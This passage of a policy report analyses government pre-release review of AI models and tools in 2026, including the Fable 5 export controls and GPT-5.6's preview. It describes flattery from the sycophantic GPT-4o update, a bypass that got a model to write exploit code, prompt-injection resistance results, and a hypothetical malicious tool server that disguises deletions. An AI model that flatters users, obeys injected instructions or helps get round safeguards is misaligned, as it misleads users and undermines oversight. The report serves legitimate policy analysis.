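| 9 July | | OpenAI launches the model publicly |

### Why the government restricted Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was given only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

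The Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed" export. The ban took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A company that already knew its users' nationalities could have continued serving Americans. Export controls are therefore an erratic substitute for a licence, because how much access they block depends on the developer's account records.

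The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the technique did not expose those abilities. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

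Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but its claim is specific, and Amazon or the government could easily have checked it. Both accounts could be true if the workaround also succeeded on harder tasks than those in Amazon's report. If it did not, the government took a model away from everyone over something people could already do with older models.

### What changed before Fable 5 returned

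Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

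Anthropic does not mention retraining Fable, and the change that satisfied the government was apparently to the safeguards around the model. Officials tested that change before letting the service resume, much as a regulator would review a licence amendment, although this change restricted the service instead of adding to it.

Fable 5 returned 19 days after users lost access to it. The controls covered only two models, so Anthropic's customers could still use older ones. Losing Mythos 5 was a bigger problem because its users were defending software against attack. Some American organisations regained access after 14 days, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for partners in the United States and abroad.

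The review also had a drawback that continued after the controls ended. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which a regulator who counted only the days of delay would miss. Anthropic had already set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so the review added to existing restrictions. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier.

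Anthropic also complains that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass is serious enough to act on. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Any approval regime would need something similar, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make safeguards that nobody can bypass. Suppose a regulator approved browser control and someone published a new prompt-injection attack the next day. Without a standard for severity, the regulator would have to improvise, as the Commerce Department seems to have done.

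*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a fragile truce in which Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic also promised to share new safeguards that it builds in response to serious bypasses, so that officials can test them. The second promise covers only repairs to a deployed service, and Anthropic did not promise to submit new tools.

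### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI's case began when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

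OpenAI's own results make the comparison with Mythos plausible. On one cybersecurity benchmark, the largest version, Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching automatically for general ways around its safeguards.

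About 20 organisations took part in the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said such a process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, companies and people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during weeks of talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Some of these changes probably concerned the safeguards, since OpenAI had said it would use the preview to test whether they blocked misuse without obstructing legitimate work. Altman's remark gives much less detail than Anthropic's account of its classifier.

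The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime. The wait was a small loss if the review prevented even one serious attack, though nobody can tell from a launch without incidents whether it did.

New modes were delayed along with the model. OpenAI announced a "max" setting, which gives Sol more time to reason, and an "ultra" mode, which divides work among several subagents. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work, the part of the service that later gained control of Chrome tabs, came out on the day of the public launch.

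This points to a weakness in reviewing only releases. A developer could quickly get clearance to launch a model with few tools, then add the more worrying ones a month later. I know of no sign that OpenAI did this with Chrome, but the incentive would exist under any system that reviewed new models and ignored later additions.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The two cases were very different legally. The Commerce Department compelled Anthropic, while OpenAI agreed to a request and describes the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the distinction means little, because every developer had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day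 the preview began.

They are right about the effect, since OpenAI had planned an open launch and waited until officials approved it. But the threat may explain less of OpenAI's behaviour than they suggest, because Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

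It did show the framework to a selected group of companies, which generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

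The public could not read the framework's text that autumn, so it could not tell whether the framework covered modes and tools added after release. The executive order directs agencies to deal with models "under development" and with access before release, so a framework that followed it closely would not cover browser control added to a model already in use. But officials could have written a broader framework, and companies could have agreed to more in private.

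The dates of later releases are weak evidence about whether each model went through a full 30 days of government access. ChatGPT Work's two new models that autumn arrived 27 days apart, so two full periods would have overlapped. That is possible, but either model might also have had a shorter review or fallen below the NSA's threshold.

### From the 2023 debate to the proposals of 2026

Americans had already debated AI licences in 2023, and OpenAI favoured them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company expected serious dangers at the time but could not yet say what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then, he argues, might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. President Biden's 2023 executive order contained only two main kinds of rules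 for AI and cloud companies, according to the Center for American Progress, and Trump repealed it. By June 2026, Amodei thought the cyber risks were clear enough to justify binding rules, modelled on those for aviation, that would let the government block or reverse a release.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, published two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. The proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would check the developers' conclusions.

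The framework presents the power to block a model more tentatively than Amodei's essay does, as a set of options. An agency could act if a company had not completed the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk.

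Anthropic's text is inconsistent about later changes. Its summary says a developer should publish a system card whenever it releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability". Browser control could well count as one. But the detailed provision requires a card only when a company deploys a model that is materially more capable in one of the four areas than any it has deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. Adding a browser to the same model might meet neither condition. The safeguards condition is still useful because it could apply to a company that loosened its filters after launch.

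OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes compulsory testing of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would run the tests and recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to launch. The developer would also have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty.

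OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when "subsequent model versions" need another evaluation, but does not say what those thresholds should be. A new tool is not a new version of the model, so adding one might never trigger an evaluation. Yet OpenAI also wants CAISI to assess the risk of the deployed system, and says federal agencies should buy only systems that have been evaluated together with their safeguards. By that reasoning, an evaluation of ChatGPT without a browser would be out of date once OpenAI added a browser.

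Neither company proposes anything like a licence amendment for each new tool. Anthropic would let an agency act on evidence that models "as deployed" are too dangerous. That could include their tools, but the agency would probably act after people had started using them. Amodei compares AI with aviation but leaves open who would classify a later change, a classification that Boeing got wrong with MCAS.

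### Secrecy, favouritism and the advantage of large firms

Critics of the 2026 reviews worry most about unchecked discretion. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It is more suspicious because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" made through individual interventions without clear rules.

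This is a strong objection to the way the administration ran its reviews, but a weaker one to approval in general. The CRTC's public process lets a losing applicant or a competitor see what happened. The Center itself thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Some secrecy would still be necessary, because a published test for cyberattack skills could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass it. But the government could keep the test questions classified and still publish who must apply, how long a review takes and the grounds for refusal.

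Firms that saw the August framework could prepare for it, while those that didn't had to guess. Even published rules may favor large companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan, argues that compulsory audits and evaluations would add a cost for any start-up trying to enter the frontier tier. High thresholds such as Anthropic's would exempt most small companies until they grew, but would leave their products unreviewed in the meantime.

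An amendment rule is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, people can connect the model to a browser without telling the developer. The rule could bind a company that offers such a combination as a service, but it could hardly bind everyone who builds one at home. Strict rules for hosted services might then push some users towards versions with no safeguards.

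### Free speech and scarce expertise

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. They have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI models. The James Madison Institute, which prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, worries that officials could make a developer explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Limiting the regulator to a short list of physical and digital dangers would reduce this risk, and court review would help enforce the limit.

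An amendment rule for tools may be easier to defend than a licence for a whole model. When a chatbot submits a form or spends money, the government can argue that it is regulating an action. That argument is weaker for a voice mode or image editing, which mainly produce expression. A regulator that could refuse an image editor because of the pictures it makes would probably face a serious constitutional challenge, except perhaps where the pictures were illegal.

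The shortage of experts is a more practical problem. A former Biden administration adviser complained that the government had not hired the people it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Khan says CAISI's main constraint would be a shortage of specialists, who can earn far more in industry and mostly come from the companies they would evaluate. Conflict-of-interest rules can limit the harm from those ties, but they also make hiring harder.

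OpenAI's deadline rule would make a shortage at CAISI worse for safety, because CAISI's evaluations would constrain developers least when it was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the developer launch automatically when the deadline passes. An extension seems better for a tool that could do irreversible harm, though automatic permission would be fine for a flashcard tool.

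The speed of the two reviews is some evidence that the government can manage such reviews. Both took less than three weeks, compared with 68 days for the fastest of the CRTC's four reviews. But they had attention from the top of the government, and two cabinet secretaries were involved in the talks over GPT-5.6. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for a government team to evaluate their main models itself. If the same team also had to approve each new browser, plugin and image editor, it would need many more people or a screening test that let most additions through.

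## ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: how often modes and tools are added and what they change

Each of the American reviews in 2026 took less than three weeks, but officials examined only a few models. If every new mode and tool also needed approval, the workload would depend on how often developers add them and on which changes count as additions.

### Three months of release notes

From 1 May to 31 July 2026, OpenAI listed 50 changes to ChatGPT in its release notes. Anthropic's *Release notes* have 18 entries for Claude in the same period, and Google's *Release Notes* have 11 for Gemini.

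The table below counts each headed entry once. An entry with several changes goes in the category of the most consequential one, as ranked by the order of the rows. A change counts as a new tool if it lets the service reach outside software or data it couldn't reach before, or do something new with software or data it could already reach. Extending an existing feature to more people, devices or parts of the service counts as wider access.

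| Kind of change | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| New mode | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Model added, replaced or withdrawn | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Wider access | 13 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Minor fixes and everything else | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 18 | 11 | 79 |

New tools and modes make up 19 of the 79 entries, or about a quarter. Eleven of the 19 let the service act in the user's accounts or on the user's computer. They include ChatGPT Work, Claude's new ability to send email through Microsoft 365, and Gemini Spark, an agent that runs 24 hours a day. The other eight only read data or produce a new kind of output. ChatGPT's personal finance feature, for example, shows users their spending but can't move money.

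Some of these classifications were close calls. On 17 June, ChatGPT's scheduled tasks became able to watch connected apps for changes. The table lists this as an improvement to an old feature, but it could reasonably be called a new mode. Another person sorting the same notes might count 15 or 25 new modes and tools.

The headings are a poor guide to how important a change is. On 8 June, OpenAI introduced one entry as an improvement to charts, tables of contents and full-screen writing, along with bug fixes. Partway down, OpenAI mentioned that ChatGPT could now send email from a connected Gmail or Outlook account, although the user still chose whether to send each draft. An official who screened applications by title would probably have let this change through.

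The count is also too low because the notes are incomplete. Anthropic's notes omit both browser tools it released on 26 August. Google's main notes omit the connections to Dropbox and Zillow Rentals listed in its *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026), and two July expansions of access recorded in its *What's new for Gemini Spark*.

The pace is also uneven. From August to October, ChatGPT's entries rose from 50 to 82, while Claude's fell from 18 to 13. Sixteen of ChatGPT's entries came on 29 September, and eight of Gemini's 11 came on 19 May. A review office staffed for the average month would sometimes receive half a month's work in one day.

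### The same model with and without a tool

The cleanest way to measure what a tool changes is to test the same model with and without it, but developers publish few such comparisons. One comes from PersonQA, a test that asks questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI originally reported that o3, a model it released in April 2025, answered 33% of the questions wrongly without a browser. With a browser, it answered 2.4% wrongly, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A user would have found o3 far more reliable with the browser, although the underlying model was the same.

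Browsing can also make the test unreliable, because the model may find the answers online instead of working them out. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on a test of correcting laboratory procedures, but the score fell after the company did more to remove this kind of contamination. To test whether browsing makes a model more dangerous, a regulator would therefore need questions whose answers have not been published.

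Tools can make a model safer in some ways and less safe in others. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, which controlled a browser. OpenAI compared how the two products' models behaved without monitors and other safeguards.

| Test | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages | 89% | 95% |
| Resists attempts to make it fetch and leak private data | 75% | 67% |
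| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 98% | 89% |

A rule that each version must be no worse than the last would have stopped this launch because of the second and third tests. The measured rates would have passed if the rule had allowed a ten-point margin, like the one Imvaria used for its lung software. OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to compensate for the worse results. In its tests, ChatGPT agent always asked for confirmation before completing a financial transaction. A regulator that looked only at the model would have overestimated the risk.

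### ChatGPT agent and biological weapons

ChatGPT agent combined existing abilities to research a subject over many steps, control a browser, run code in a terminal and read the user's connected accounts. OpenAI treated the launch as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the first time it had given a model that rating. Under its policy, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

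OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met this definition and described the rating as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. The company reasoned that recent gains might each look minor but could together put a model over the threshold.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, concluded that the agent performed at about o3's level except where finding and combining many sources helped. Eight people from SecureBio tested a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. It also failed virology questions that o3 usually failed.

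Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. They thought it could do days of research in minutes, which would mainly help people who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could delay a moderately experienced person by months. On OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold.

These results don't isolate the effect of the tools, because the agent was also a new model. But the gains appeared mostly where browsing should help, so the tools probably account for much of them. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out, however, that the agent performed similarly to earlier models such as o3. That is compatible with OpenAI's decision, because a model just below a threshold doesn't need to improve much to cross it.

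Because of the rating, OpenAI had the agent refuse prompts that might be intended to help someone make a bioweapon and used systems that flagged potentially unsafe requests for expert review (Fortune, 2025). Three weeks later, OpenAI gave the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and again without definitive evidence. The company would apparently have taken the precaution in August even if it had skipped it in July.

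The agent's behaviour also changed while SecureBio was testing it on two sets of questions. It had been searching and running code over many steps, but it began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. Whatever the cause, those scores were a poor measure of the agent people would use. To avoid this problem, a regulator would have to insist on a fixed version for testing and then check that the public got the same one.

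### When developers reassess a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to assess any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't address. The examples include agents that substantially extend what AI can do, small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features. The FRONTIER Act's examples of a substantial modification are nearly identical to the last group, so its drafters may have borrowed them.

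This trigger could cover a browser, but only if the browser might cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far above the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the California and New York laws. A tool that emptied a few thousand inboxes would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the EU code of practice, is closer to the lower American thresholds. As the code requires, OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model's risks might fail. It also treats the abilities it finds in testing as a minimum, partly because better software around the model may reveal more later, which is a good reason to test again when the software improves. But OpenAI decides which conditions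 to record, and a regulator would want to read them before OpenAI added the first new tool.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 treated small changes differently, calling for a full reassessment when a model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The time limit requires no judgement about whether any one tool matters, but it would leave a dangerous tool unexamined for up to six months.

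These triggers all concern greater capability, but some of the riskier changes to ChatGPT relaxed a limit instead. When ChatGPT agent launched in 2025, it paused on sensitive sites, such as a signed-in email or bank account, if the user stopped watching. In August 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT Work complete tasks on signed-in websites and told users they could hand off a task and step away, though the service still asked before consequential actions such as payments. On 14 September, OpenAI changed the default for new health-data connections so that ChatGPT could use the data without asking each time, except for sensitive actions. More than 70% of users with the feature had already chosen that setting.

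OpenAI's defences had improved since 2025, so the looser limits may be reasonable. But a screening test that covered only new tools would have missed the second change.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The best-known bad update to ChatGPT added no mode or tool. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

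OpenAI attributed the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. Its usual automated tests gave good results, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. It later said this had been the wrong decision and that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

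A regulator that reviewed only new modes and tools would never have received an application for this update. Even if it had reviewed every update, it could still have approved this one, since the available numbers were favourable. A small public trial would probably have exposed Grok's undressing function, but here the trial results were misleadingly good because people enjoy being flattered. The most useful evidence was the testers' vague unease, and an official might have found it hard to refuse an application on that basis.

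Such updates remain common. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant, which it called its most-used model in ChatGPT, on 28 May and again on 24 June 2026. The June version was supposed to adapt better when users push back on an answer, which is an improvement if the user is right but flattery if the user is wrong. These changes affect far more people than a new tool such as the DigitalOcean plugin, which sets up rented servers for programmers, though the plugin looks more like something to regulate.

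One drawback of widening the rule to cover models is that it would nearly double the number of entries, adding 17 for models, some of them withdrawals, to the 19 for modes and tools. OpenAI also argues that, for the related risk of harmful manipulation, monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. The GPT-4o case gives that argument some support, since users identified within days what the tests had missed.

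### Tools that the developer does not add

Users and outside software owners increasingly decide when a chatbot gains a tool, whereas an amendment rule is based on the assumption that the licensed company decides. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, lets any software describe its functions in a form that a chatbot can use. For example, the owner of a booking system runs a small program called an MCP server, and a user gives the chatbot the server's address and signs in. The chatbot receives a list of functions, such as "find a table" and "cancel a reservation", and can call them during a conversation. The owner can add functions to the list later.

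Either an employer or an individual may make the connection. OpenAI lets administrators of business workspaces set up their own ChatGPT apps for GitHub Enterprise, Snowflake and Databricks by supplying details such as a server's address. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes*, a collection of Anthropic's update notices, includes a December 2026 change that lets paying customers connect a remote server to Claude by typing one command.

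Websites can now supply tools too. Since 31 August, the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app has been able to discover functions that a web page offers through a related standard, WebMCP, without a separate connection. ChatGPT's set of tools can therefore change whenever it opens a new page. A licence that named every permitted tool, as Corus's conditions name every signal, would quickly go out of date.

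A regulator could instead approve the general ability to connect outside software, on conditions such as requiring the user's confirmation before any purchase, message or deletion, whoever supplied the function. This standing authority would make the developer responsible for the part it controls. But the developer would have to recognise which functions need confirmation from descriptions written by strangers, and the operator of a malicious server could describe "delete all messages" as "tidy inbox".

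Developers already do some checking themselves. Since 25 September, outside companies have been able to submit plugins to Anthropic's directory through a portal and track their review. Enterprise customers can also scan third-party plugins for malicious content. A regulator could set standards for such directories and inspect them, much as the FAA delegates checks to manufacturers. As with that delegation, the company's commercial interests, in this case in having more plugins, could affect its judgement. The directory's review wouldn't cover a private server that a user connects directly.

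Users of a downloadable model add the tools themselves, and there may be no licensee to apply for approval. Whoever runs a service that the model signs in to can still set limits. A bank, for instance, can refuse automated transfers from any model.

### How many applications would be waiting

If reviews are completed as fast as applications arrive, the number pending equals monthly arrivals multiplied by the length of a review in months. With 30 applications a month and reviews lasting 154 days, as the CRTC's review of Leamington's four services did, about 152 would be pending. With three applications a month and 30-day reviews, about three would be pending.

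The release notes allow more realistic arrival rates. These cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only, and assume one application for each entry.

| What needs approval | Applications a month | Pending with 30-day reviews | Pending with 154-day reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 79 changes | 26 | 26 | 132 |
| New tools, new modes and changes of model (36) | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| New tools and modes (19) | 6 | 6 | 32 |
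| Only those that can act for the user (11) | 4 | 4 | 18 |

A small office could probably manage the narrowest rule with 30-day reviews, since it would have about four cases open at a time. The broadest rule looks unworkable at the CRTC's pace, because 132 cases would be pending, most of them about changes like longer custom instructions or a rearranged sidebar.

These averages assume the office finishes reviews as fast as applications arrive. If 26 arrive each month and the staff can complete 20, the backlog grows by six a month and the waiting time keeps rising. Developers would also respond to the rule. They might combine five tools in one application, which would shorten the queue but lengthen each review, or drop minor tools that weren't worth applying for.

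The models would also keep changing during a long review. ChatGPT had nine model entries in 92 days, and at that rate it would have about 15 during a 154-day review. However, some of the nine were retirements, and none affected every part of the service.

### When the wait is worth it

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on what the delay costs and what the review might prevent. A simple calculation says that it pays when

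chance of serious harm > (daily value lost × days of delay) ÷ (chance that the review catches the problem × harm avoided).

Suppose, for illustration, that each day without a new tool costs users $1 million, that a review has a 50% chance of catching a serious problem, and that catching it would avoid $1 billion of harm. A 30-day review would then cost $30 million and avoid an expected $500 million of harm if the tool is dangerous, so it is worth doing if the chance of serious harm is above 6%. For a 154-day review, the chance must be above about 31%.

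The longer review is hard to justify even if it is more thorough. If the extra 124 days raised the catch rate from 50% to 100%, they would still cost another $124 million, which would be worthwhile only if the tool had at least a 25% chance of causing serious harm. Very few additions to ChatGPT can have been that dangerous.

Screening strongly affects whether a review is worth its cost. If exactly one of the 79 changes in the release notes would cause the $1 billion harm, and the other figures stay the same, each change has only a 1.3% chance of being the dangerous one, so reviewing them all for 30 days would not be worth the cost. If the regulator reviewed only the 11 that can act for the user, and these included the dangerous one, the chance would rise to 9% and a 30-day review would be worth it, though a 154-day review still would not. But if the dangerous change was something like the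 GPT-4o update, screening for the power to act would exclude it from review, and the remaining reviews would not prevent the harm.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is $10 billion, the threshold for a 30-day review falls to 0.6%. For flashcards, with perhaps $10,000 of value a day and $1 million of possible harm, it rises to 60%. People who disagree about prior approval may be assuming different figures for the worst case. Experience is little help in choosing a figure, since no new chatbot tool has yet caused a disaster that large.

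The formula leaves out the regulator's salaries, the applicant's paperwork and the possibility that the regulator refuses a safe tool, which would harm users much more than a few weeks' delay. It also counts every addition as a convenience, although some are safeguards. In June 2026, OpenAI extended Lockdown Mode, which reduces the risk of data theft by prompt injection, to every signed-in user. A 30-day delay would have left those users at higher risk for longer.

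It also omits some benefits. A developer that knows an official will examine its tests may run better ones, so a review can prevent harm even if it finds no problems. The regulator may also attach a condition that makes a tool safer while keeping most of its value. And a single figure for harm doesn't show who bears it. The users who gain from a photo editor are mostly not the people whose pictures it alters, such as the women whom Grok's users digitally undressed.

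Finally, "harm avoided" should exclude harm that a quick response after launch would have prevented anyway. OpenAI started withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, and TikTok suspended its rewards a week after the European Commission's first request. For changes like those, a quick response might prevent much of the $1 billion in harm, but it would prevent very little if a tool sent money to criminals or published private photographs.
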